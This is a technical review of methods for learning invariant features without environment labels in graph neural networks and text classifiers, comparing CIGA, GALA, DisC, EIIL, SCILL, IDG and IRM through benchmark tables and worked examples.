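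For the two-piece graphs below, the numbers give the strength of the invariant and the spurious correlation. The last row predicts drug potency on new scaffolds and uses ROC-AUC. All figures are per cent, over five runs:

| Data | ERM | CIGAv2 | GALA | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece, 0.8 and 0.6 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 74.4 ± 7.3 | 83.3 ± 0.9 | 83.0 ± 0.6 |
| Two-piece, 0.8 and 0.9 | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 49.2 ± 7.7 | 76.5 ± 1.9 | 77.8 ± 1.8 |
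| Two-piece, 0.7 and 0.9 | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 38.6 ± 5.2 | 64.4 ± 4.8 | 65.6 ± 4.5 |
| Coloured digits | 20.8 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 12.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.7 |
| DrugOOD, EC50 scaffold | 62.1 ± 2.7 | 65.8 ± 1.1 | 65.5 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 0.9 |

CIGAv2 does no better than ERM when the spurious correlation is stronger than the causal one, as expected from its entropy condition. RIG and GALA both do far better, and the difference between them is mostly within the noise. When Halder and colleagues left out RIG's redundancy step on the 0.8 and 0.9 data, accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 77.0%, so the assistant and the contrastive constraint seem to account for nearly all of RIG's gain.

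On the same data, predictions from RIG's spurious subgraph were 56.8% accurate, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. Halder and colleagues interpret this as a sign of balance. It could equally mean that the subgraph still contains part of the true motif, unless the spurious features also predict the label in the test data.

### When the invariant feature is the easy one

DisC and CD-GNN identify the spurious feature only by how easy it is to learn, and RIG's assistant relies on much the same idea. Fan and colleagues support this assumption with the high accuracy of ordinary GNNs on biased test images. In datasets where a flat colour fills the background, that accuracy shows which feature a trained network relied on, but not which feature it learned first. If anything, the evidence from heterophilic graphs goes against the assumption. Wang and colleagues report that the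 training loss rose early on, which they attribute to misleading neighbourhood patterns. A feature that raises the training loss is hardly easy to fit, so there is no particular reason to expect the spurious branch to absorb it.

The assumption holds in the two-feature example. If the spurious branch learns only the spurious feature, with 85% confidence, and the causal branch is undecided, the weight W is 0.19 when the spurious feature is correct and 0.73 when it is wrong. In the reweighted data, the spurious feature is correct about 59% of the time. The invariant feature is still correct 75% of the time, because the two features' errors are independent given the label, so it is now the better predictor for the causal branch to learn. DisC's weighting can therefore work in this example, where CIGA's entropy condition fails.

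If the error rates are reversed, so that the invariant feature is wrong 10% of the time and the spurious one 25%, the spurious branch learns the invariant feature. After reweighting, that feature is correct only 61% of the time and the spurious one 75%, so the "causal" branch learns the shortcut. This swap would not be visible in the training loss. CIGA requires the invariant part to be the stronger signal, while DisC requires it to be the weaker one, and a practitioner without other information does not know which case applies.

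### Parts that do not come apart

DisC's mask divides a graph's edges between two subgraphs, but both keep every node's features, including colour, so the losses must keep colour out of z_c. The mask scores each edge using only the raw features of the two nodes it connects. This works for superpixels, whose features include position and colour. In a molecule described only by atom types, however, every carbon–carbon bond would get the same score, whether or not it belonged to the causal group of atoms. Some parts of a graph may also be neither causal nor spurious, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way split does not cover this case.

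Swapping works less well when the branches are poorly separated. If z_b contains part of the digit's shape, swapping it gives the causal classifier a mixture of two digits labeled as only one of them. Fan and colleagues give this as the reason swapping helped DisC but seldom helped LDD and sometimes made it worse.

Even if the two parts are perfectly separated, combining parts from different examples may not produce a valid example. For the digits, a swapped pair represents a possible image, such as a zero on a green background. But a molecular scaffold restricts which groups can attach to it, so some swapped pairs would correspond to no molecule. Worse, the label may depend on the combination. If a group were toxic only when attached to a certain ring, pairing it with the vector of a different ring would still produce a training example labelled "toxic", and the classifier would learn something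 false.

### Why independence does not identify the cause

CIE penalises dependence between the branches on the grounds that causal and spurious features are in theory independent. CD-GNN starts from the opposite observation, that the two are often entangled in heterophilic graphs, and uses the penalty to separate them. In biased training data the two are dependent because the bias makes them occur together. In the pooled two-feature data, the invariant and spurious features agree 67.5% of the time, a correlation of 0.35, so the branches would incur a penalty even if one held exactly the invariant feature and the other exactly the spurious one.

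Other splits incur no penalty. Suppose one branch holds the spurious feature X₂ and the other holds the product X₁X₂, which shows only whether the two features agree. They agree 67.5% of the time whether X₂ is +1 or −1, so the branches are exactly independent, and together they preserve all the information in X₁ and X₂. The same is true if the first branch holds X₁ instead of X₂. The penalty is therefore zero whether the "causal" branch contains the invariant feature or the shortcut. Swapping the branches' names doesn't change the penalty either, because dependence is symmetric. The penalty would also be zero if one branch were pure noise.

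## Learning invariance without environment labels

Differences between environments could show which of two branches holds the causal features, but a method without environment labels needs a substitute for them. DIR and GREA generate new environments by recombining parts of the training graphs. EIIL, MoleOOD and GIL infer an environment for each example from the data. Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that neither substitute is reliable without further assumptions, and the two-feature example shows why.

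### Generating environments from an estimated split

DIR and GREA join the kept subgraph Ĝ_c of one training graph to the remainder Ĝ_s of another and give the new graph the label of the first. With n training graphs, there are n² combinations. If the split is right, houses appear with hexagons, ladders and wheels from other graphs, and the label is still "house". In the pooled two-feature data, this raises the spurious piece's error rate from 0.15 to 0.5, which is chance, while the invariant piece's stays at 0.25. Comparing the recombined graphs with the originals therefore reveals the shortcut.

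Now suppose the model identifies the two pieces the wrong way round. Each spurious piece then keeps its own graph's label, and each invariant piece comes from a random graph. The invariant piece's error rate rises from 25% to 50%, so it no longer predicts the label, while the spurious piece's stays at 15%. An invariance penalty that compares the original graphs with the new ones would make matters worse by favouring the spurious piece, because its error rate is the same in both sets.

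This mistake is a likely one here, because the split comes from a model trained on data in which the spurious piece predicts the label better. A partial mistake does partial damage. If Ĝ_c includes a few hexagon edges, every recombined graph pairs those edges with the label again. (The embedding swaps in DisC depend on a correct split in the same way.)

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

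EIIL takes a reference model, typically trained with ERM, and searches for the two-group split of the examples on which that model most strongly violates the invariance condition. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a majority group, where the spurious correlation holds, and a minority group, where it fails.

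In the two-feature example, ERM always predicts the label that the spurious feature indicates. The majority group is therefore the 85% of examples on which the spurious feature is right, and the minority group is the other 15%. The invariant feature is wrong 25% of the time in both groups, because the two features err independently given the label. The inferred groups are more useful than the real environments because they raise the IRMv1 penalty on the pooled spurious-only classifier from 0.015 to 2.24, a factor of about 150.

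EIIL, like DisC, backfires when the invariant feature is more reliable than the spurious one. Its reference model then relies on the invariant feature, which is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so an invariance penalty on these groups would discard it.

GIL infers environments by clustering, and MoleOOD treats the environment as a hidden variable and estimates it with a variational loss. A better estimation method would not necessarily help, because the pooled data may not contain the information these methods need.

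### Why the pooled data cannot settle it

Chen and colleagues consider two environments with error rates (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), where the first number in each pair belongs to the invariant piece. With environment labels, one can see which piece is stable. When the data are pooled without labels, each piece is wrong 20% of the time. Both are right in 64% of the graphs, only the invariant piece is right in 16%, only the spurious piece is right in 16%, and both are wrong in 4%. Swapping the two pieces leaves these four numbers unchanged, so the same pooled data could have come from environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), where the other piece is stable. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

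*ZIN* (2022) had already reported such cases for data other than graphs, and proposed using auxiliary information about the environments. Chen and colleagues object that this information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that nobody can verify that it is suitable without further assumptions. They instead propose two conditions on the training environments.

**Variation sufficiency** requires that for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in how well it predicts the label, while the invariant subgraph predicts the label equally well in both. This excludes shortcuts that are equally reliable throughout training. If a spurious subgraph is wrong 15% of the time in every training environment, it satisfies the definition of invariance there, and even perfect environment labels would not expose it. A practitioner with environment labels could test the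 condition for a particular candidate feature, but not for features nobody has thought of. Without environment labels, this test is impossible, and the only support for the condition is knowledge of how the data was produced, for example that several laboratories contributed molecules.

**Variation consistency** is meant to exclude the exchangeable example. As printed, it requires only that H(C|Y) and H(S|Y) differ in every training environment. The environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) meet that requirement, with entropies of 0.72 and 0.47 bits in the first and 0.72 and 0.88 bits in the second. The accompanying explanation makes clear that Chen and colleagues intend the stronger condition that the same part correlates more strongly with the label in every environment. Checking this requires knowing which part is spurious. They defend the condition by arguing that the way molecular data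 are collected can hardly reverse the relative strengths of a functional group and a scaffold.

Even the stronger reading does not make the invariant part identifiable. The proof of the impossibility result works for any pair of pooled error rates, equal or not, so it also applies to the running example:

| | Motif's error rate | Attached shape's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| If the motif is invariant: one environment | 25% | 10% |
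| If the motif is invariant: other environment | 25% | 20% |
| If the attached shape is invariant: one environment | 20% | 15% |
| If the attached shape is invariant: other environment | 30% | 15% |
| Pooled data, either way | 25% | 15% |

Both versions satisfy variation sufficiency, because the spurious part's error rate changes between environments. Both also satisfy variation consistency, because the attached shape is the better predictor in all four environments. The pooled data are identical, but the invariant part is the motif in one version and the attached shape in the other. The two conditions are therefore not enough to identify the invariant part. One also needs to know whether it is the stronger or the weaker predictor, and CIGA's entropy condition and DisC make opposite assumptions about this.

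### GALA

Chen and colleagues designed GALA to work in both directions. It keeps CIGA's subgraph extractor and contrastive loss but changes which graphs the loss compares:

1. Train an assistant model that is prone to the shortcut, usually an ordinary GNN with ERM.
2. Divide the training graphs according to whether the assistant predicts their labels correctly.
3. For each graph, take as positives the graphs with the same label and a different assistant prediction, and as negatives the graphs with a different label and the same assistant prediction.
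4. Train the extractor and classifier with the classification loss plus the contrastive loss on these comparisons.

Suppose houses usually come with hexagons and cranes with ladders, so the assistant model predicts "house" whenever it sees a hexagon. It then labels a house with a ladder "crane". The positives for this graph are houses with hexagons, and the negatives are cranes with ladders. The graph resembles its positives if the extractor keeps the house, but its negatives if the extractor keeps the ladder. CIGA gets such informative comparisons only by chance.

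In the two-feature example, with one positive, two negatives and opposite vectors for the two forms of a piece, CIGA's average contrastive loss was 0.82 for the spurious piece and 1.10 for the invariant one. Under GALA's sampling, the spurious piece never matches the positive and always matches the negatives, so its loss rises to log(1 + 2e²), or 2.76, while the invariant piece's loss stays at 1.10. The contrastive loss is now lower for the invariant piece, but its weight must be large enough to offset the spurious piece's lower classification loss.

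An assistant that fits the training data too well makes very few mistakes, so Chen and colleagues repeat the rarer kind of graph two to four times. They use only the wrongly predicted graphs as anchors, and they train the main network with ERM for ten epochs before adding the contrastive term. In some runs they replace the assistant's predictions with clusters of its internal vectors. These clusters matched the true groups well on artificial graphs but poorly on the drug data, which have many more environments.

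Chen and colleagues argue that when the invariant part is the stronger predictor, the assistant learns both parts, so its mistakes are mostly graphs dominated by the spurious part. The two-feature calculation does not support this. If the invariant part is wrong 15% of the time and the spurious part 25%, the ERM assistant's predicted label depends only on the invariant part. The invariant part then has the loss of 2.76, and GALA's contrastive term favours the spurious part. The term must favour the spurious part in one of the two orderings, because the pooled data are the same in both.

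The accompanying theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the two sets of graphs already separate the spurious correlations, meaning that the most predictive spurious subgraphs from the two sets share no information given the label. As with CIGA's agreement term, if the graphs are drawn independently given the label, every subgraph meets this condition, including the invariant one.

### What GALA's experiments measure

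The main test uses two-piece graphs with three classes. A piece of strength 0.8 copies the label with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes one of the three types at random, so it matches the label in 86.7% of graphs. In the test data, the spurious piece has a strength of 0.33. The column headings give the strengths of the invariant and the spurious piece in training, and the entries are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

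| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM with subgraph extraction | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| EIIL | 77.0 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| CIGAv1 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
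| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

GALA has a large lead when the spurious correlation is the stronger one. At strengths 0.7 and 0.9, it beats CIGAv1 by 29 points (standard deviations 1.1 and 3.2) and comes within six points of the oracle, while CIGAv1 matches ERM.

GREA and GIL did well in the first two columns, but an extractor trained with plain ERM did just as well. Their generated or inferred environments changed the extractor's accuracy by at most about three points in any column, and usually lowered it. EIIL stayed close to ERM in every column, even the last two, where its majority and minority groups should have exposed the shortcut. DisC should also have done well in the last two columns, but it didn't. Chen and colleagues think it destroys too much of what the network has learned. Its results were also unstable, with standard deviations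 between 8 and 18 points.

GALA's success in the first two columns seems to contradict the impossibility result, but the validation data probably explain it. In those data, the spurious piece's strength was lowered by 0.2, with a floor of one third. A validation set with a different spurious correlation is effectively a second environment and supplies information that the pooled training data lack. Chen and colleagues used this set to choose among seven weights for the contrastive term and between assistants. A weak contrastive term would leave something close to ERM with subgraph extraction, which scores within a point of GALA in these columns. The comparison is reasonable because every method had access to the same validation set, but it does not test learning from pooled data alone.

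GALA also had the highest average on all eight of the more realistic datasets. On six drug datasets it beat ERM by between 0.8 and 3.8 points of ROC-AUC, closing about 13% of the average gap to the oracle. Some of these gains are within the noise, such as 77.6 ± 2.9 against 76.4 ± 1.6 on one assay split. MoleOOD scored below ERM on five of the six.

On the coloured-digit graphs, GALA reached 68.9%, compared with 21.6% for ERM, 15.8% for CIGAv1 and 50.3% for DisC. This is the first result in this comparison that clearly beats guessing on that dataset, and it approaches the 75% that perfect recognition of digit shapes would give. The validation images again had the reversed colours of the test set, so they helped GALA find the direction of the bias.

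### What inferred groups must expose

GALA and EIIL both divide the data by whether a biased model predicts each example correctly. Chen, Xiong and colleagues derive two criteria that such groups must meet for an invariance penalty to remove the shortcut. They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, which holds in the two-feature example but generally fails under FIIF.

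Under the *falsity exposure* criterion, any function of the spurious features that predicts the label must predict it better in some groups than in others. Otherwise, the best classifier under the invariance constraint will use that function.

The *label balance* criterion requires the same class proportions in every group. Without it, even the right feature looks unstable, as the genre words in plot summaries did when the class proportions changed. For example, one group may be 80% positive and another only 20%. If an invariant feature has a 25% error rate, the probability of a positive label when the feature is +1 is then 0.92 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. The invariance constraint would therefore reject a feature it should keep.

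With one binary spurious feature and balanced classes, as in the two-feature example, the majority and minority groups meet both criteria, but with two spurious features they can fail to. Chen, Xiong and colleagues built a version of the coloured digits in which colour is wrong 10% of the time and the position of a small black patch is wrong 30% of the time. A reference model that uses both features follows colour whenever they disagree, so the majority group contains the images with the right colour and the minority group those with the wrong one. The patch is wrong 30% of the time in both groups, so it appears invariant. GALA's comparisons can miss a shortcut in the same way, because one that never changes the assistant's prediction is equally reliable among the examples the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong.

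SCILL, their alternative, groups examples by the reference model's score, regardless of whether the model was correct. It starts with all the examples in one group and compares the scores of the two classes with a t-test. If the statistic exceeds 10, SCILL splits the group at the median score and repeats the test on each half. In the final groups, the score has little relation to the label. SCILL then weights each example by P(Y = y)/P(Y = y | group), which balances the classes across groups, and trains with an invariance penalty.

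In the test images, colour and patch are both random, so a network that follows them scores 50% and an ideal reader of shapes 75%. The columns differ in whether the validation images resembled the training or the test images:

| Method, all but ERM with the IRMv1 penalty | Training-like validation | Test-like validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Exact majority and minority groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
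| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL without label weights | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| SCILL with the true spurious features | 61.1% | 70.2% |

SCILL is clearly better than EIIL, but the patch cannot explain all of the difference. Shape is wrong 25% of the time and the patch 30%, so an ideal classifier using only these two would follow shape whenever they disagreed and score 75% on the test images. With the exact groups and test-like validation, the network scored 80.1% on images with the training bias, which is more than shape and patch together allow. It must still have been using colour, the feature that these groups do expose.

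The label weights also seem to contribute more than the penalty. In the two-feature example, 85% of the labels are positive in the group where the spurious feature is +1, so positive examples there get a weight of 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 and negative ones 0.5/0.15 = 3.33. Once the other group's labels are balanced in the same way, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and ERM on the weighted data would ignore it without any invariance penalty. Removing the weights from SCILL reduced its performance to ERM's level. Chen, Xiong and colleagues do not report a test with the weights but no penalty.

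In the language experiment, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 pairs, hypotheses that share many words with the premise usually follow from it. HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, removes that pattern. On MNLI, EIIL's groups badly violate label balance, with a ratio of one label to another of 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

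BERT was trained, and its settings chosen, on ordinary MNLI data. On HANS, ERM scored 64.9% (± 3.0), EIIL with IRMv1 65.4%, and SCILL with IRMv1 69.1% (± 1.8). Without label weights, SCILL scored 64.3%. Its accuracy on MNLI was 82.8%, compared with 84.1% for ERM. Two older methods, which adjust the training loss using the same reference model but use no groups or invariance penalty, scored 69.2% and 69.1% on HANS. The language results therefore give little reason to prefer the invariance penalty.

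The reference model in this experiment used hand-made measures of word overlap instead of raw text. One measure was whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The researchers had therefore specified the shortcut in advance, which avoids the impossibility result by supplying the kind of outside knowledge that the result requires.

### Measuring distributional invariance instead

Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, remove the comparison between environments from the training loss. Their method, IDG, relies on their Invariant Distribution Criterion, according to which the distribution of the causal subgraph changes less across environments than that of any other subgraph. Molecules, for example, share a small set of functional groups, while the rest of their structure varies widely.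 The training data must still come from several environments, but the environments don't need to be labeled.

The proof depends on an assumption close to its conclusion, that environments mainly change the non-causal part. The theorem is also too strong. A single-carbon subgraph has the same distribution in any two sets of organic molecules, so it shifts no more than the causal subgraph does, but it is useless for prediction. A spurious part can also keep its distribution while its relation to the label changes, as in the two-feature example.

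IDG measures shift without environment labels by the length (L2 norm) of the vector that the network computes for a subgraph. Qiu and colleagues trained GNNs with ERM and found shorter vectors on out-of-distribution test graphs. When they replaced a growing share of edges with random ones, both vector length and accuracy fell steadily. To explain this, they argue that a trained layer amplifies only a few directions. The singular values of its weight matrix give the amplification in each direction, and a few are large while many are near zero. Graphs unlike the training data align poorly with the amplified directions, so their vectors are shorter.

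As in CIGA, an extractor selects a fixed share of edges, usually half, and a predictor classifies the resulting subgraph. The extractor minimises

CE − λ₁·log‖H‖ + λ₂·L_comp,

where CE is the classification loss, H is the predictor's vector for the subgraph, and L_comp is an entropy term on the edge scores. Qiu and colleagues set λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.01, so doubling the vector's length lowers the loss by 0.07. The predictor minimises CE alone. Each epoch trains the predictor with the extractor frozen and then the extractor with the predictor frozen, so the extractor can lengthen the vector only by choosing different edges.

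A long vector shows that a subgraph resembles the training data, but not that it is causal. A hexagon that accompanied most houses in training resembles that data just as closely as the house does. The norm may be larger for the house if the attached shapes are more varied, which would make IDG suited to much the same data as CIGA. The pooled two-feature data is as ambiguous for IDG as for every other method.

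IDG nevertheless had the best average over three runs in 11 of 13 test settings. On motif graphs with a shift in the base, it scored 82.5%, against 63.8% for ERM and 75.5% for LIRS, the strongest earlier method. On coloured digits from the same benchmark collection, IDG scored 55.3%, ERM 27.8% and LIRS 49.9%. On molecules, IDG's margins over earlier methods were mostly below one point.

Most of IDG's improvement over ERM comes from components other than the norm term. Without the term, IDG scored 49.6% on the coloured digits, so the term accounts for about 6 of the 27.5 points gained. On one drug dataset, it accounts for 4 of the 13 points gained. On the motif graphs with a base shift, removing it lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.1%, although 77.8% is well below the 82.5% in the main results for the same setting. Adding the norm term to an ordinary GNN made almost no difference.

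The motif dataset also marks which edges belong to the motif. When the base shifted, the extractor kept 44% of the motif edges with the norm term, up from 40% without it, and the share of kept edges that belonged to the motif rose from 69% to 74%. When graph size shifted, IDG scored 73.2% on the test graphs, 20 points above ERM, yet only 34% of the edges it kept belonged to the motif.

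## Invariance penalties on text

If pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature, other information is needed. Metadata can often provide it, because most text collections record who wrote a document, where it appeared and when. The genre, website, author or year can each serve as an environment label. A researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can also construct environments by sampling or editing the texts so that the shortcut is more reliable in one part of the training data than in another.

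An invariance penalty can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label differs between the chosen groups. Suppose an actor's name matches the sentiment in 90% of the reviews on one website and 80% on another. Splitting by website reproduces the two-feature example, and IRM can reject the name. But if the two websites supply equal numbers of reviews every year, splitting the same reviews by year gives 85% in every group, and the name appears invariant. Splitting by website can also do harm if one website's users grade more harshly than the other's. Words such as "dull" and "moving" then have an unstable relation to the rating, so the penalty discourages the classifier from using them even though it should.

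### Environments that come with the data

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, includes three language tasks:

| Task | Prediction | Environment | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Which of eight demographic identities it mentions | Lowest true positive or true negative rate over the identities |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | The reviewer (5,008 in training) | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
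| Py150 | Next token of a program | The code repository (over 5,300 in training) | Accuracy on class and method names |

Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on this benchmark. The way the tasks define their environments might explain this, though nobody has shown that it does.

In CivilComments, the suspected shortcut is the mention of an identity. If we group comments by whether they mention, say, Muslims, the mention doesn't vary within either group. Like the hospital's boilerplate, it reveals the environment, so IRM never tests whether its relation to toxicity is stable.

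The Amazon task may have the opposite problem, which is that no fully invariant predictor exists. In the examples, one reviewer gives five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", and another gives four to a product with one small fault. If reviewers mean different things by five stars, the relation between the text and the rating changes between environments.

### Constructed environments for natural language inference

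Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, built their environments deliberately. Their task was natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task of MNLI and HANS. (Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as a test with natural genres as environments. It contains no such test. Every pair of environments differs in the strength of a known bias, so what it compares is synthetic biases with natural ones.)

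An artificial bias is easy to vary, but a natural one has to be measured first. Dranker and colleagues trained a model that saw only the biased feature, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They counted pairs as unbiased if the model's output was close to uniform, and excluded pairs on which two labels were nearly tied. The remaining pairs counted as aligned with the bias if the model guessed the label correctly and misaligned if it guessed wrongly. The number of pairs sampled from each set determines the bias's strength (the aligned share of the biased pairs) and prevalence (the biased share of all pairs). For example, 700 aligned, 300 misaligned and 250 unbiased pairs give a strength of 0.7 and a prevalence of 0.8.

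They ran four experiments of increasing realism. In the first, a premise and a hypothesis of one letter each match or differ, and an extra letter gives away the label 80% or 90% of the time, with 25% label noise. The second adds artificial marker words to real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The last two use biases that occur naturally: patterns in the hypothesis, such as negation, and word overlap between the two sentences. All but the first fine-tune BERT, so the whole encoder is trainable. The table shows performance in per cent on test data where the bias always points to a wrong label:

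| Experiment | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Marker words in SNLI | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Hypothesis bias in SNLI | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Overlap bias in MNLI (macro F1) | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

The results with letters match the theory's prediction. With marker words, a model trained on unmarked text scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost. The gain was small partly because ERM did not rely heavily on the markers. The sentences predict the label with about 90% accuracy, compared with only 80% for the markers.

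For the natural biases, the improvement is within the noise or close to it. Annotators agreed less often on the misaligned pairs, which suggests that these pairs are harder and that shortcuts explain only part of the low scores. The overlap result also combines two opposite effects. On entailed pairs with little word overlap, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 59.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points for IRM. On non-entailed pairs with high overlap, it fell from 80.7% to 77.8%. Consistent with that drop, IRM did worse than ERM on HANS, the test set built around pairs of this second kind.

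Dranker and colleagues then varied strength, prevalence and the amount of training data one at a time. IRM tended to beat ERM when all three were high, but lost its advantage or became unstable when any of them was low. For overlap bias, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set. Some runs on the natural biases collapsed to near-chance accuracy, apparently because the network had learned the uninformative representation that always satisfies the constraint. This failure is visible on the training data, so a practitioner could discard those runs.

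### Invariant language modelling

In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) applied the invariance principle to the language model itself. They continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from their context. Such a model may give "he" a higher score than "she" in a sentence about the best doctor, although nothing in the sentence indicates gender. If the association with "doctor" varies between environments, an invariant model should drop it. It should still score "she" higher where a later clause refers to the doctor as "she", because that relation holds in every environment.

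Their method has no penalty. It adapts IRM-games, a version of IRM in which each environment e has its own output layer, or head, w_e on top of a shared encoder φ. With n environments, the prediction for a context x is

softmax( (1/n) Σₑ w_e(φ(x)) ).

Training cycles through the environments. A batch from environment e updates φ and w_e, while the other heads stay fixed but still contribute to the prediction. IRMv1 instead has a single classifier and a gradient penalty whose weight λ is a hyperparameter.

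If the heads are linear and training reaches a point where no environment can lower its loss by changing its own head, the averaged head is optimal in every environment, which satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. But training does not always reach such a point. If the representation contains only the spurious feature of the running example, one environment pulls the average score towards 2.20 and the other towards 1.39, so one head keeps growing and the other keeps shrinking while the average stays in between.

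With linear heads and plain gradient descent, the method is essentially ordinary training. The average of the heads' outputs equals the output of a single head with averaged weights. Updating one head moves this averaged head in the same direction as ordinary training would, but with a step n² times smaller, and the encoder receives exactly the usual gradient. The equivalence need not hold in the experiments, because practical heads often contain a nonlinear layer and most optimisers adapt their step sizes. Any benefit from taking turns must come from these differences or from how the data are sampled.

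Sampling probably affected the results of Peyrard and colleagues' gender experiment. They left one part of a text collection unchanged and swapped the gendered words in the other. In test sentences, they hid gendered words and compared the model's scores s_f and s_m for the female and male alternatives. Their bias measure is 1 − H₂(s_f/(s_f + s_m)), where H₂ is the entropy in bits of a two-way choice. Equal scores give 0, and scores of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.28. Ordinary training removed most of the bias only when the two parts were about equally large. Invariant training did as well when the swapped part was one tenth the size of the unchanged part. Two other multi-head baselines fell between the ordinary and invariant models. But invariant training takes equal turns on the two parts, which already gives them equal weight and would balance the gendered words without any invariance.

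The test with natural environments used the Pile, a collection of 20 kinds of text, with 11 for training and 9 held out. DistilBERT's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per predicted word, fell from 31.5 to 30.3 on the held-out kinds and from 26.0 to 20.3 on the training kinds. The gain was several times larger on the training kinds, which looks more like better optimisation than the removal of shortcuts, because a method that gives up environment-specific regularities should, if anything, lose accuracy there. On GLUE, a set of standard language tasks, the average score rose by 0.3 points.

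### Three kinds of shortcut on three datasets

Grunenwald and colleagues returned to IRMv1 in a simpler setup, training only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. ERM and IRM therefore adjust the same weights and differ only in the objective. The three tasks are to predict whether Amazon readers found a book review helpful, which of four categories an AG News article belongs to, and whether an IMDB film description is of a thriller or a romance.

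Each dataset received all three kinds of shortcut described earlier. Two training environments differ in the shortcut's reliability, and the test set reverses it:

- **Label-generated:** a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", stands before every common function word. It matches the label in 70% of the texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. A fifth of the training labels are wrong, so that the task itself does not dominate.
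- **Confounding:** a hidden variable sometimes overrides the true label, and the inserted word is a copy of that variable with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the test set the copy is always wrong. On the Amazon data, by the stated probabilities, the word agrees with the training label in about 94% and 86% of the texts, while the true label agrees with it in only 80%.
- **Selection bias:** nothing is inserted. The sampling favours, for example, long romances and short thrillers (70% and 90% of the texts), and the test set contains only short romances and long thrillers.

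The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Shortcut | Dataset | In distribution: ERM | In distribution: IRM | OOD: ERM | OOD: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
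| | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Compared with ERM, IRM raises OOD accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowers in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The OOD gains vary this much mainly because ERM's OOD accuracy varies widely, while IRM's stays between 64% and 84%.

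IRM probably still relies on the shortcuts to some extent. A classifier that ignored them would do about equally well whether or not they were reversed, but IRM's accuracy is lower on the reversed data in eight of the nine settings, and by almost 20 points for confounding on Amazon. Under selection bias, the gap may arise because the atypical texts are harder to classify. There is no reference model trained without the shortcut, so the results don't show how much more accuracy could be recovered.

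The confounding results deserve less confidence than the rest. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 after a search over four values, and the results of that search contradict the main results. In the search, ERM had higher OOD accuracy than IRM under confounding on every dataset and at every level of label noise. On Amazon with 20% noise, ERM scored 75.2% and the best IRM setting scored 72.3%. Yet Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM did better throughout. The search may have used a different version of the shortcut, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

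It also ranked the values of λ by OOD accuracy, which a practitioner could not do. This could matter for the smallest gains, but it cannot account for gains of 40 or 50 points. For label-generated shortcuts at the 20% noise level used in the main experiment, OOD accuracy usually differed by only a few points across the four values.

### How much the environments must differ

To find out how much variation IRM needs, Grunenwald and colleagues narrowed the gap between the shortcut's reliability in the two environments while keeping the average at 85%. A gap of 0.20 means reliabilities of 75% and 95%. With a gap of zero, the environments are identical and IRM has nothing to compare. The researchers report that even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and that OOD accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

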